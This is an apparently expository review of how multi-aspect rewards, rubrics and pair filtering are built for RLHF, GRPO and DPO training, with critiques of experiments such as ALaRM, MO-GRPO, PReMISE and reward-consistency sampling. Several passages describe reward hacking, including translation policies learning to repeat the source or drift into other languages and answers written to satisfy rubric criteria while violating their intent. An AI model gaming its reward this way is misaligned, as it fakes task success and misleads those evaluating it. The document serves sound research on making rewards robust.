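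Later work on translation gives clearer examples of biased holistic rewards. In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) examined MetricX, which predicts human ratings of translations on a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is best. For an English sentence that was supposed to be translated into Chinese, MetricX gave −2.36 to a Korean translation and −2.05 to a Chinese one with an invented clause at the end. In some language pairs, training on such scores taught the policy to repeat the source sentence instead of translating it.

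To remedy this, they added aspects that cover what MetricX misses. A translation in the wrong language gets −25. Any other translation gets its MetricX score plus 20 times a word-alignment score, which falls if the translation omits source words or adds words that have no match in the source. With this reward, an 8-billion-parameter translation model's average rating from Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in training, rose from 57.25 to 67.03. *Translation with Thought* (2026) describes a similar problem. When its policy was trained only on a score for similarity of meaning, that score stayed high while BLEU fell rapidly, so the final reward combines the two.

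A rule that selects for agreement could easily have rejected these corrections. It might also reject a check on the output language, as ALaRM's rule did with language confidence. If a policy nearly always writes in the right language before training, most of the variation in the check's score will be noise. But the check becomes useful if training later pushes the policy into another language. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) saw this in *MO-GRPO* when they trained a Llama model to translate into Chinese with rewards for accuracy and readability. The share of outputs in other languages rose from 14.7% to 68.7% under ordinary GRPO, then fell to 1.2% after they added a penalty for the wrong language to the readability reward.

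### Did discarding make training more stable?

The paper gives no direct evidence that it did. The appendix adds only training settings, prompts and full win-rate tables, so the spread over three seeds is again the only measure of stability.

In the translation experiment, ALaRM's average win rate varied less than the holistic-only policy's under UltraRM (0.26 points against 0.76), but more under gpt-3.5-turbo (2.11 against 1.00) and much more on grammar (4.46 against 0.40). The single-aspect runs test the selection step more directly because they compare a chosen aspect with rejected ones under the same rule. Under UltraRM, the chosen aspect had the largest spread of the four in both tasks. Under gpt-3.5-turbo, the chosen aspects were mixed, with factuality having the smallest spread and grammar the second largest. Three seeds are too few to show that the chosen aspects were less steady,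 but these results don't suggest that they were steadier.

Lai and colleagues write mostly about stabilising the supervision signals, which could mean making the reward itself less noisy, even if training runs vary as much as before. They could have tested this without training any policies, by checking whether the combined reward agrees with human choices more often than UltraRM does, but they report no such check.

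The translation experiment has the same gap as the question-answering one. Its weighted sum uses only the chosen aspect, so comparing it with ALaRM tests the threshold rule but not the decision to discard the other aspects. The single-aspect runs don't test that decision either, because none of them combines several aspects.

### An experiment that would settle it

A proper test would take less compute in translation, where a run took about an hour on eight GPUs. It needs a run with the holistic reward alone, a run with each of the three aspects separately, and a run with all three together. Each run with aspects should be done both with and without the threshold, to separate the threshold's effect from that of discarding aspects. Another run should give every token above the threshold a bonus of 0.5, whether or not LanguageTool flags it. If that policy did as well as ALaRM, grammar would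 have contributed nothing.

For the run with all the aspects, setting every weight to 1 in the training command that Lai and colleagues published would be a poor test, because grammar's bonus would outweigh the others. Ichihara and colleagues show how much scale matters in their training of Sarashina, a Japanese model, to translate from English. They used two rewards, a readability score and BLEURT, which is a learned measure of translation accuracy. Ordinary GRPO adds the raw rewards, so the readability score dominated because it varied more. Their method, MO-GRPO, standardises each reward within the group before adding them.

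| Training method | BLEURT | Readability | Preferred to the starting model by GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.66 | 0.70 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |

Training on BLEURT alone gave a BLEURT score of 0.70, so including readability lowered the score by only about 0.01. A developer who had seen only the GRPO result might have concluded that readability conflicts with accuracy and dropped the readability reward. Scaling each reward in advance, using its mean and variance on older data, also prevented the problem. *CAT-Translate* (2026) has since used MO-GRPO to train Japanese-English translation models on several rewards at once.

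However, putting rewards on equal scales doesn't remove a real trade-off between them. When Ichihara and colleagues combined a reward model that gives long answers higher scores with a reward for matching a reference length, MO-GRPO barely changed a Qwen model's scores on the two rewards (5.55 and 0.42 before training, 5.51 and 0.44 after). They consider this the right outcome when both rewards matter. But a policy that hardly learns will also have smooth reward curves and little variation between seeds, so a test of stability has to measure how much each policy improved.

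With 16 seeds for each of the ten versions, the experiment would take about a week on one eight-GPU machine. If win rates against a fixed set of translations varied by two points between seeds, 16 seeds would be enough to detect a two-point difference between versions about 80% of the time. They would also be enough to detect a difference in stability if one version's spread were about 1.7 times another's. With three seeds, it would have to be about six times the other's. People, or a judge model with no role in the training, should compare the translations, and the results should cover every aspect, including those the policy wasn't trained on.

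The single-aspect runs would help explain any gain in stability. If grammar alone were more stable than all three aspects together, but readability alone were just as stable as grammar, the gain would come from having fewer rewards rather than from agreement with UltraRM. If the policy trained on all three were as stable as the others and its translations were easier to read, discarding readability would have changed what the policy learned without improving stability.

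## Rubrics: dropping criteria that disagree with the overall preference

A rubric often has ten or twenty criteria, most of them much narrower than the aspects that ALaRM kept or discarded. One common reason for discarding a criterion is that it disagrees with people's overall preferences.

### From criteria to a reward

In the simplest kind of rubric reward, a judge model answers yes or no to each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

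$$R(x,y) = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k(x,y)}{\sum_k w_k},$$

where $g_k$ is 1 if answer $y$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives a weight of 3 to correct advice, 2 to naming a source and 1 to staying under 100 words. An answer that meets only the first criterion gets 3/6, or 0.5. So does a short answer that names a source but gives wrong advice.

Each criterion is an aspect reward with only two values, so rollouts often tie on it. The rubric reward is a weighted sum of the criteria and, like any weighted sum, can hide disagreement between them. If every rollout in a group meets a criterion, the criterion adds the same amount to every reward, and GRPO removes that amount when it subtracts the group mean. A criterion therefore affects training only in groups where some rollouts meet it and others don't.

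### PReMISE: selecting criteria one at a time

In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) look for criteria that a developer can reuse across many prompts. They start from 1,000 pairs of answers with a known preference. A language model lists qualities on which the answers in each pair differ, then merges those that measure the same thing. For UltraFeedback, this reduced 3,151 candidate criteria to 711. Only 40 of these each combined ten or more candidates, and the first version of the rubric used 20 of the 40.

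This procedure favours criteria on which answers often differ, even if people don't care about the difference. Roy and colleagues therefore added a selection step. A judge scores both answers in each pair from 0 to 10 on every criterion, and they calculate

$$a_c = \frac{\#\{\text{applicable pairs where the preferred answer scores higher on } c\}}{\#\{\text{applicable pairs}\}}.$$

They keep the criterion if $a_c$ is at least a threshold $\eta$, and otherwise drop it without trying to rewrite it. They don't give a value for $\eta$.

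Without ties, $a_c$ is 1 minus the inconsistency rate, except that it compares the criterion with preference labels instead of a holistic reward model. Ties count against the criterion here, the opposite of their effect in ALaRM. The rule could therefore drop a criterion just because most answers meet it, even if it is nearly always right when answers differ on it.

The paper gives length and brevity as examples of qualities that differ between the answers in many pairs but agree with the overall preference only about half the time. The table shows how the step would treat brevity and two other criteria. The numbers are invented and cover only pairs in which the two answers' scores differ.

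| Criterion | Pairs with different scores | Preferred answer scores higher | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is brief | 900 | 450 | 50% |
| Supports its claims with evidence | 400 | 280 | 70% |
| Admits uncertainty early | 150 | 96 | 64% |

Brevity separates more pairs than the other two criteria combined, so it would rank first by frequency. But with a 60% threshold for agreement with the overall preference, the selection step drops brevity and keeps the other two.

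Dropping brevity makes the rubric better at predicting preferences. Suppose brevity and evidence have equal weights, equal score gaps and independent errors. On pairs that differ on both criteria, both favour the preferred answer 35% of the time, both favour the other answer 15% of the time, and they cancel the remaining 50% of the time. Guessing when they cancel gives 60% accuracy, compared with 70% for evidence alone.

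A criterion that agrees with the overall preference half the time only adds noise to predictions, but in training it always rewards the same thing, here shorter answers. Whenever two rollouts do equally well on the other criteria, brevity alone determines their advantages. A policy trained with this criterion would learn to write less, so dropping it changes what the policy learns, even if people don't care about length.

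Even if people prefer the shorter answer in 50% of pairs, they may still care about length. Half of the 900 pairs might be quick factual questions, where people prefer the shorter answer 90% of the time, and the other half requests for an explanation, where they prefer it 10% of the time. A brevity criterion limited to quick questions would match people's preferences on 90% of them, but the selection step would still discard the general criterion because it uses only the average across all pairs. A second procedure in PReMISE, which rewrites criteria that are easy to exploit, could fix this, because one of its seven permitted edits restricts a criterion to the prompts where it makes sense. However, Roy's team uses the procedure only to reduce exploitation, not to repair criteria that fail the preference test.

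### What the selection step gained

Roy and colleagues tested the rubrics on up to 3,000 new pairs from each of four datasets, with three judge models and two ways of asking for a verdict. On average, the judges picked the preferred answer on 65.0% of pairs with the first rubric and 68.6% after selection.

But the judges did about as well without a rubric. In one of the six combinations of judge and prompt, the judge often failed to give a usable verdict without one. Over the other five, accuracy averaged 68.7% without a rubric, 65.1% with the first rubric and 68.5% after selection. So selection mostly restored the accuracy that the judges had lost by using the first rubric.

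The gain also came mainly from UltraFeedback, where it averaged 10.6 points, compared with about 1 to 2 points on each of the other datasets. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4. The first rubric for it included several criteria that favour short, plain answers, such as using the simplest structure that works and leaving out anything not directly relevant. Roy's team also tested a method that summarises a dataset's preferences as a few rules, and one of its rules for UltraFeedback was to choose the answer with the more detailed explanation. If the labels do favour detail, the selection step may have gained accuracy by removing the criteria that favour short answers, which is an improvement only if users also prefer detailed ones.

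Learned weights seem to give much of the same gain without dropping any criteria. The team also fitted a logistic regression that predicts the preferred answer from the difference between the two answers' scores on each criterion. With the first UltraFeedback rubric and scores from DeepSeek-V3, the regression was right on 80.4% of pairs. When DeepSeek-V3 was given the same rubric and produced a single overall verdict, it was right on 73.4%, and selecting criteria raised this to 82.7%. The comparison is rough because the regression used different pairs, but it suggests that reweighting could give about three quarters of the improvement. However, some of the learned weights may be negative, which would make them unsuitable for training, as with readability in the compositional models of Go and colleagues.

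The experiment replaced the criteria that failed with others from the pool, so both versions of the rubric had 20 criteria. It therefore didn't test the effect of removal alone. The new criteria were narrower, and on UltraFeedback the number of rubric criteria that applied to a typical prompt fell from 11.5 to 6.8.

The new rubric wasn't reliably harder to exploit. In a test of this, one model wrote answers meant to score highly on a criterion while violating its intent, and another model checked whether the high-scoring answers did violate it. The success rate of these attempts fell from 46.4% to 43.2% on average, but on UltraFeedback, where accuracy improved most, it rose from 39.4% to 42.4%. Exploitability matters more for training than for evaluation, because training rewards a policy for finding such answers.

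### Filters that discard a whole rubric

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu et al., 2026) and *CDRRM* (Liu, Yang et al., 2026) write a new rubric for each prompt and keep or discard it as a whole. A language model sees the preferred and the rejected answer and writes criteria that explain the preference. A judge then compares the two answers using the rubric, and the rubric is kept only if the judge picks the answer labeled as preferred. If a prompt has more than two answers, *OpenRubrics* also requires the judge to be correct on at least half of all the pairs. The remaining rubrics are used to train a smaller model that writes rubrics for new prompts.

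This filter keeps or discards each rubric as a whole, so it doesn't remove conflicts within a rubric. Suppose a rubric has eight equally important criteria, and the preferred answer wins on five and loses on three. The rubric's verdict matches the label, so all eight criteria stay, including the three that favour the rejected answer. If the preferred answer wins on only three, the filter discards all eight, including those three, along with the training pair, so in effect it selects training examples more than criteria.

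The filter is also fairly easy to pass, since a judge that ignored the rubric would still match the label whenever its own judgment was correct. *OpenRubrics* built its data using Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite as the judge, which averaged 64.9% on the benchmarks without any rubric. If the training pairs were about as hard, roughly two thirds of useless rubrics would pass. The filter can also keep wrong labels, because the model that writes the rubric is given the label and can invent criteria that justify it, and a judge that follows those criteria will agree with the label.

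The main experiments in the two papers don't isolate the filter's contribution to accuracy. In *OpenRubrics*, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that wrote its own rubrics and judged by them averaged 57.7% across the benchmarks, and the trained system averaged 70.1%. The 12.4-point gain combines the effects of the filter, writing rubrics from labelled pairs and fine-tuning two models. The ablation in *CDRRM* tests a different step, in which a model analyses each answer in detail before writing any criteria. Average accuracy was 85.8% with this step, 79.0% without it and 76.4% with no rubric.

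*CDRRM* also tested deleting criteria at random. Most rubrics in the data it examined had at least seven criteria. Deleting a few from each and retraining the reward model lowered its accuracy by at most 0.42 points, from 95.65%. The paper concludes, plausibly, that many criteria are redundant. But if random deletion does so little harm, unchanged accuracy after filtering doesn't show that the filter picks the right criteria. A fair test would compare the filter with random deletion of the same number of criteria.

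Of these papers, only *OpenRubrics* reports results for trained policies, and they are for its whole system. It used its reward model to choose the preferred answers for DPO training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The policy's average on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, rose from 77.3 to 79.5, whereas choosing the answers with ArmoRM lowered it to 76.0. On HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, the score rose from 21.6 to 23.8, compared with 22.5 using ArmoRM. *OpenRubrics* reports no policy trained with unfiltered rubrics, so other parts of the system may account for all of the improvement. PReMISE and CDRRM leave policy training to future work. These papers therefore provide no direct evidence that filtering criteria makes training more stable.

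### Prosa: comparing criteria with a ranking of models

Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026), in *Prosa*, filter single criteria, but they compare each one with a ranking of models instead of with preference labels. Prosa is a benchmark of 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. Three judges checked the answers of 16 language models against 12,920 yes-or-no criteria, all with equal weight. Five filters then removed 4,512 criteria, or 34.9%:

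- The trivial filter removes a criterion that all 16 models meet.
- The impossible filter removes a criterion that no model meets.
- The misaligned filter removes a criterion that the two highest-scoring models fail and the lowest-scoring model meets.
- The unstable filter removes a criterion if one judge's verdict on the same model changes across three repeated evaluations.
- The last filter drops any conversation with no criteria left, which removed 19 of them.

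The first three filters use the majority verdict of the three judges. Only the misaligned filter discards criteria for disagreeing with overall quality, and Malaquias Junior and colleagues don't report how many it removed.

Most of the improvement in the benchmark's consistency came from replacing overall scores with criteria, before any filtering. When the judges gave each answer a single overall score, the two that differed most agreed on only 7 of the 16 positions in the ranking. With unfiltered criteria they agreed on 14, and with filtered criteria all three judges agreed on all 16. Filtering appears to have made the benchmark more consistent, but the evidence is weak because the filters used verdicts from the same judges on the same models.

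The average gap between neighbouring models also grew by 47%, from 2.22 points to 3.26, but mostly because there were fewer criteria to divide by. A model's score is the percentage of criteria it meets, so removing criteria on which all the models get the same verdict widens every gap. If all 4,512 removed criteria had been of this kind, the gaps would have grown by 54%. The average gap measured in number of criteria fell slightly, from about 287 to 274. In GRPO training, a criterion with the same verdict for every rollout doesn't affect the advantages, so removing it would only save some judging.

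The misaligned filter could change the advantages, and it relies on just three models' answers. Suppose a user asks for a reply under 100 words. The two best models write long, careful replies and fail the criterion, while the weakest writes two sentences and passes. The filter would remove the criterion as inverted, although the best models made a mistake. It would also miss most useless criteria. If each model passed or failed at random with equal chance, the pattern that triggers removal would occur only one time in eight.

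### Yuanbao Search: criteria that subtract

Some criteria are useful because they oppose the rest of the rubric. Lu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *From Relevance to Utility*, describe such a rubric for Yuanbao Search, a search system developed at Tencent. A policy picks three to eight documents from a list of about twenty, and a language model then writes the answer from them. Each query has its own rubric. Positive criteria list the information that the documents must contain between them, and negative criteria list defects that none of them should have. The reward adds up the weights of the positive criteria that the set meets and subtracts a deduction for each defect:

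$$R = \sum_i c_i\, p_i - \sum_j d_j\, n_j,$$

where $p_i$ is 1 if the set meets positive criterion $i$, and $n_j$ is 1 if any document in it has defect $j$.

Suppose the query asks about the performance and price of a new tablet. The rubric gives 0.6 for covering performance and 0.4 for covering price, and deducts 0.5 for an outdated price. A set of documents with a performance test and the official price gets 1.0. Adding an old article with last year's price lowers the reward to 0.5. Without the deduction, both sets would get 1.0, because an extra document can never lower the reward when all the criteria are positive. As a result, the policy isn't trained to leave out a bad one.

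An agreement test could still remove many negative criteria. Most sets of documents presumably avoid any particular defect, so a negative criterion would tie on most pairs and look nearly trivial. It would also often conflict with the positive criteria, because an extra document may add missing information but also introduce a defect.

Defects have even more influence on the 0-to-3 grades that Lu and colleagues give single documents to train the earlier stages of the search. Any defect reduces the grade to 0, however much useful information the document contains. This is the opposite of ALaRM, which settled conflicts in favour of overall quality.

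### Deciding which criteria to drop

Pruning is most clearly useful when a criterion measures something people don't value, or when the judge can't apply it consistently. Repeating the judge's evaluation will reveal inconsistency. To find criteria that people don't value, a developer can calculate how often each criterion agrees with the overall preference for each kind of prompt. A criterion that agrees about 50% of the time in every group is a good candidate for removal. One that agrees 90% of the time in some groups and 10% in others needs a narrower scope or weights that depend on the prompt.

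A share far below 50% calls for more caution. Suppose the answer that admits uncertainty wins only 20% of 400 pairs. The standard error is two points, so this isn't chance. The criterion may be badly worded, or labellers may prefer confident answers even when they're unjustifiably confident. In the second case, dropping the criterion would improve agreement with the labels but remove the policy's incentive to admit doubt. Agreement figures can't distinguish these explanations, but a knowledgeable person who read a few dozen of the pairs probably could.

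Criteria that enforce a firm requirement shouldn't have to pass an agreement test. Roy and colleagues exclude safety rules from the intended use of their method because such rules are meant to override preferences. But a developer could easily test a safety rule by accident, since their procedure found in the HH-RLHF data a criterion against helping with harmful requests. If the labellers had put helpfulness first, as InstructGPT's did when they labelled training data, that criterion could have failed the test. A developer therefore has to set such criteria aside before calculating agreement rates.

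Rare defects cause a similar problem, because the answers available before training may contain too few of them to show how useful a criterion is. A policy can start producing a defect once nothing in the reward discourages it, as the translation models did when they drifted into other languages. The judge can keep scoring a dropped criterion during training without the score counting toward the reward. If the policy's scores on that criterion start to fall, the developer can add it back to the reward.

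## Training only on pairs where the aspects agree

A developer can keep every aspect and remove only the training pairs on which the aspects disagree, whereas dropping a criterion from a rubric removes it for every answer. Two papers do this for DPO, starting from nearly the same formula. Xu and colleagues keep a pair only if its preferred answer scores higher on every aspect. Zhang and colleagues rank pairs by how strongly the other aspects support the label and keep the highest-ranked pairs.

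### Reward consistency and its lemma

A pair with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$ is reward-consistent if

$$r_j(x,y_w) > r_j(x,y_l) \quad \text{for every aspect } j.$$

This is a strict form of Pareto dominance because it allows no ties. Every weighted sum with positive weights therefore picks the same winner. The short, correct answer and the full answer with a false claim would not form a consistent pair, because their ranking depended on the weights.

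Xu and colleagues support the definition with a lemma about MODPO, the multi-objective version of DPO that Tsoi and Dönmez used. Let $m$ be the policy's log-probability ratio (policy over reference model) for $y_w$ minus the same ratio for $y_l$. Let $\Delta r_2$ be the second reward's gap between the two answers, and $w_1$ and $w_2$ the weights. The loss for one pair is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w_1}\, m - \frac{w_2}{w_1}\,\Delta r_2\Big).$$

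The lemma holds that the extra gradient from the second objective does not oppose the first objective's gradient if and only if the pair is consistent. The proof differentiates the loss. Whatever the second reward is, the update raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, in the same direction. Only its size changes, in proportion to

$$\sigma\Big(-\frac{\beta}{w_1}\, m + \frac{w_2}{w_1}\,\Delta r_2\Big).$$

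At the start of training $m$ is 0, so without the second objective this factor is 0.5. With equal weights, a gap of +1 on the second reward raises it to 0.73 and a gap of −1 lowers it to 0.27. The second objective lengthens the step in the first case and shortens it in the second, which is what "opposing" means in the lemma.

This result is weaker than it sounds. MODPO still moves the policy towards $y_w$ on an inconsistent pair, only more slowly. A longer step on a consistent pair doesn't guarantee that the policy will become more harmless on other prompts, despite the claim in the paper's abstract of ensuring improvement on all objectives.

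The "only if" part also fails with three objectives. The formula contains the sum $w_2\Delta r_2 + w_3\Delta r_3$, which can be positive even when one gap is negative. With equal weights and gaps of +0.8 and −0.2, the extra gradient supports the first objective even though the pair is inconsistent. Xu and colleagues write that the proof extends to more objectives, but only the "if" part does.

### Making a harmless model helpful

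To test the idea, they trained a Llama-3 model for harmlessness, then trained it with DPO on helpfulness pairs from UltraFeedback. (An appendix names HelpSteer2 as the source, but the results match the paper's other UltraFeedback figures.) They compared training on all the pairs, only the consistent ones, and only the inconsistent ones. The harmless rate is the share of answers to harmful requests that a safety classifier accepts. The helpfulness win rate is measured against the model before its harmlessness training, with GPT-4o as the judge.

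| Second stage of training | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.38% | 35.90% |
| Consistent pairs | 90.96% | 43.35% |
| All pairs | 56.53% | 72.29% |
| Inconsistent pairs | 43.12% | 74.12% |

Training on consistent pairs preserved harmlessness, and the inconsistent pairs caused most of the decline in it. Harmlessness improved only very slightly, by about three requests if the test used the standard list of 520.

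Training on consistent pairs raised the win rate for helpfulness by only 7 points, about a fifth of the 36-point gain from training on all pairs. With a win rate of 43.35%, the model trained on consistent pairs still lost more often than it won against the model that had received no preference training.

The two versions of the paper explain this loss differently. The first, *Reward Consistency* (Xu, Tong and colleagues, 2025), suggests that filtering removed useful information about helpfulness, while the final version suggests that the filtered dataset was too small. The results in the table fit the first explanation better, because training on the inconsistent pairs, which are also only part of the data, gave the highest win rate. Size could still be the cause if there were far fewer consistent pairs than inconsistent ones, but neither version reports how many there were. Training on a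 random subset the same size as the consistent one would have settled the question.

The method of scoring harmlessness may also matter. The score is the reward that DPO defines implicitly, which measures how much training on harmlessness had raised an answer's probability. A pair passes the test if that training had already shifted probability from the rejected answer towards the preferred one. Training on such pairs probably repeats much of what the model has just learned, which would explain why it changed the model so little.

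### Generating consistent pairs

Because filtering leaves a smaller dataset, Xu and colleagues make new pairs with a method they call reward consistency sampling. For each prompt, they sample eight answers and add the two original ones. They score all ten on every aspect with reward models, remove any of the 45 possible pairs that isn't consistent, and keep the remaining pair with the largest score gap. They measure this gap on the current objective if the model is learning one objective after another, or on the weighted sum if it is learning them together.

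One of their examples asks whether people should be allowed to marry their siblings:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no, with genetic and legal reasons | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 2: some history, then advice against it | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3: a bare no | 0.4 | 1.0 |

The aspects agree only on how to rank answers 1 and 2, so the policy learns to prefer answer 1 to answer 2. Answer 3 is the most harmless but the least helpful, so the aspects disagree whenever it is compared with another answer, and it appears in no training pair. The policy therefore never learns whether a bare no is better or worse than an explanation.

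The new pairs improved the results considerably, but only part of the improvement came from the consistency test. The table shows the two effects separately. In the first three rows, the model learned harmlessness and helpfulness together. In the last four, it learned harmlessness first, then helpfulness from HelpSteer2.

| Order | Training pairs | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
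| Together | Original | 56.15% | 71.05% |
| Together | New, largest weighted gap | 94.03% | 70.06% |
| Together | New, largest weighted gap among consistent pairs | 96.34% | 77.01% |
| In turn | Original | 71.24% | 60.24% |
| In turn | New, largest helpfulness gap | 70.00% | 69.56% |
| In turn | New, largest helpfulness gap among consistent pairs | 84.15% | 62.85% |
| In turn | New, random consistent pair | 86.73% | 55.04% |

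The paper's headline figure is an average gain of 23 points over the original data when the model learns both objectives together. About 18 of those points came from using new answers and choosing pairs with a large gap, without any consistency test. Adding the test contributed the other five or so and improved both scores, probably because a large gap on one aspect can hide a loss on another. For example, a pair with gaps of +0.9 in harmlessness and −0.3 in helpfulness has a larger average than a pair with +0.25 on both, so selecting by the average alone would favor the first pair and train the policy to be less helpful.

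When the model learned the objectives in turn, using the test to choose pairs raised harmlessness by 14 points and lowered helpfulness by 7. Xu and colleagues count this as an improvement because the average of the two scores rose, but that average gives both objectives equal weight. A developer who cared mostly about helpfulness would have preferred the pairs chosen without the test.

Different learning rates also confound the comparison with the original data. According to the appendix, the rate was 0.0001 for the original pairs, but 0.00002 for the new UltraFeedback pairs and 0.00001 for the new HelpSteer2 pairs. A rate five or ten times lower would by itself help a model keep the harmlessness it had already learned.

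Generating the data takes fairly little compute. For 10,000 prompts, sampling took 15 minutes and training took 40 on eight GPUs. A developer can reuse the pairs to train a different model. A Mistral model trained on pairs made with Llama-3 also became more harmless and more helpful than one trained on the original data.

Consistent pairs become much rarer as the number of aspects grows. If $k$ rewards are unrelated, they all favour the same answer in a share $2/2^k$ of pairs. With four rewards, ten answers to a prompt would contain between five and six consistent pairs on average. With 15, only about one prompt in 360 would have any. Real rewards are usually correlated, so consistent pairs should be more common in practice, but they were still scarce in *STAGE* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which used 15 aspects. Strict consistency left fewer than 2,000 training pairs from 20,000 prompts.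 The paper replaced it with a looser version that kept more data, and a small Qwen model trained that way averaged 38.6 over 16 benchmarks, compared with 39.3 for PPO on all 15 rewards at once.

### Allowing some inconsistent pairs

Xu and colleagues suggest loosening the rule when strict consistency is hard to achieve. One way is to add back 5–10% of inconsistent pairs whose violation is small. They argue that such pairs may teach the policy about the trade-off itself and make the data more varied. These are their results on UltraFeedback:

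| Inconsistent pairs added | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.42% | 71.13% |
| 5% | 83.07% | 71.67% |
| 10% | 82.11% | 73.04% |
| 20% | 75.00% | 74.28% |

Up to 10%, the policy lost about as much harmlessness as it gained in helpfulness. Going from 10% to 20% lowered harmlessness by another seven points and raised helpfulness by only one. The paper doesn't report the spread across seeds, so it is uncertain exactly where the tradeoff becomes poor, and the order of the 5% and 10% rows could easily reverse.

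The other way is to require agreement only between some of the aspects. In one experiment, a model already trained for harmlessness and helpfulness was then trained for truthfulness. When all three had to agree, its harmless rate was 62% and its helpfulness win rate was 76%. Dropping the requirement on helpfulness changed these to 72% and 73%, while dropping the requirement on harmlessness instead changed them to 55% and 78%. Truthfulness stayed at about 68% in all three cases. Choosing which aspects must agree therefore works much like setting weights, and the developer still has to decide which aspects to prioritize.

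Training only on consistent pairs does seem to make the explicit weights less important. When the model learned both objectives together, moving the weight on harmlessness from 0.8 to 0.2 lowered the harmless rate only from 97.5% to 93.8% and raised the win rate from 71% to 79%. Training was stable in the sense that changing the reward produced a similar policy. This would be expected, since the filter removes the pairs whose winner depends on the weights, so the weights only affect which of the remaining pairs is chosen. Xu and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment without the filter, so it is unclear how much the filter steadied the results.

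### Preference divergence

Zhang and colleagues start from a dataset in which each pair has a label for only one aspect. One pair might say which answer is more honest, and the next which is more helpful. They want a policy that maximises the average of all $\kappa$ aspect rewards, with the usual KL penalty. The best such policy is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\kappa\beta}\sum_{k} r_k(x,y)\Big).$$

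Taking logarithms and solving for the reward on the labelled aspect $k$ gives

$$r_k(x,y) = \kappa\beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \sum_{k' \neq k} r_{k'}(x,y) + C(x),$$

where $C(x)$ depends only on the prompt. It cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry model, because both answers share the prompt. With $M = \beta m$, the loss for a pair is

$$-\log\sigma(\kappa M + \text{PD}), \qquad \text{PD} = -\sum_{k' \neq k}\big[r_{k'}(x,y_w) - r_{k'}(x,y_l)\big].$$

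PD, the preference divergence, is negative if the other aspects together support the label and positive if they oppose it. With equal weights on all the aspects, this loss equals the MODPO loss in Xu's lemma. Both papers therefore start with a formula that keeps every pair and gives conflicting ones less influence, but both then discard pairs instead.

Here are four invented pairs with three aspects: helpfulness, truthfulness and conciseness. All four have a label for helpfulness. The last column is the factor that scales the update at the start of training.

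| Pair | Truthfulness gap | Conciseness gap | PD | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.6 | +0.3 | −0.9 | 0.71 |
| B | +0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.60 |
| C | +0.1 | +0.1 | −0.2 | 0.55 |
| D | −0.7 | −0.5 | +1.2 | 0.23 |

A developer who keeps half the data would choose pairs A and B by preference divergence, but A and C by reward consistency. Pair B has a conflict over conciseness, but a large advantage in truthfulness outweighs it. Pair C has no conflict, but the other aspects hardly distinguish its answers. Preference divergence thus depends on both whether the aspects agree and how large their gaps are.

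In practice the gaps on the other aspects are unknown, because each pair has only one label. Zhang and colleagues estimate them with a small 3-billion-parameter reward model, trained on 30% of the data and prompted differently for each aspect. They rescale its predictions and clip each gap to between −1 and 1, so that no single aspect dominates the sum.

### The selection theorem

Suppose a developer can keep only a share $\lambda$ of the pairs and will train on them with ordinary DPO. The aim is a low value of the loss above, measured over the whole dataset. The theorem gives an upper and a lower bound on that loss and shows that keeping the pairs with the most negative PD minimises both. It assumes that:

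- on the kept pairs, the trained policy's margin $M$ lies between $c_1$ and $c_2$;
- on the discarded pairs, the average margin is at most $c_0$, and the average loss without the PD term is at most a constant $l_1$;
- every reward lies between 0 and $r$, and $\frac{2(\kappa-1)}{\kappa}\, r \le c_2 - c_0$.

For the upper bound, the proof shows that replacing a kept pair with a discarded one that has a more negative PD can't raise the bound. This is because training helps most where the loss is steep. In the example, raising $\kappa M$ from 0 to 1 lowers the loss on pair A by 0.60 and on pair D by only 0.16, so a limited budget is better used on A. This step also requires $c_1$ to be positive, which means the policy has learned to favour the labelled answer in every kept pair.

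The last condition may not be as mild as claimed. With four aspects and rewards between 0 and 1, $c_2$ must exceed $c_0$ by at least 1.5. If the margin on discarded pairs averaged zero, the policy would need a margin of 1.5 on its best-learned pair, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 82%. The paper doesn't report the margins.

A more serious limitation is that the bounds use the same constants whichever pairs the developer keeps, although the choice of pairs affects what the policy learns about the pairs left out. Minimising two bounds on a loss also need not minimise the loss itself. The argument does show that pairs like D are of little use when the budget is limited, but experiments would be needed to find out whether they do harm.

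### Results with 30% of the data

The main experiment used the version of UltraFeedback in which 10% of labels conflict with the overall preference. This version has 63,452 pairs and four aspects. The table shows how often a Llama-3.1-8B model's answers beat GPT-4's on AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for length. The last column shows results from the same test with 30% conflict.

| Training data | Win rate, 10% conflict | Win rate, 30% conflict |
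|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 14.00% | 14.00% |
| All pairs, original aspect labels | 21.14% | 16.44% |
| All pairs, relabelled by average rating | 22.21% | 22.21% |
| All pairs, loss with the PD term | 24.73% | 20.99% |
| Random 30% | 19.56% | 18.82% |
| 30% chosen by a single reward model | 23.34% | 21.76% |
| 30% with the most negative PD | 26.11% | 24.71% |

Selection by preference divergence did best in both columns. Selection and training together took 18.6 GPU-hours, compared with 33.6 for ordinary training on all the pairs. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method also beat training on all the pairs (22.2% against 15.6%). It did so again on HelpSteer, where Zhang and colleagues kept half the data (12.1% against 10.0%).

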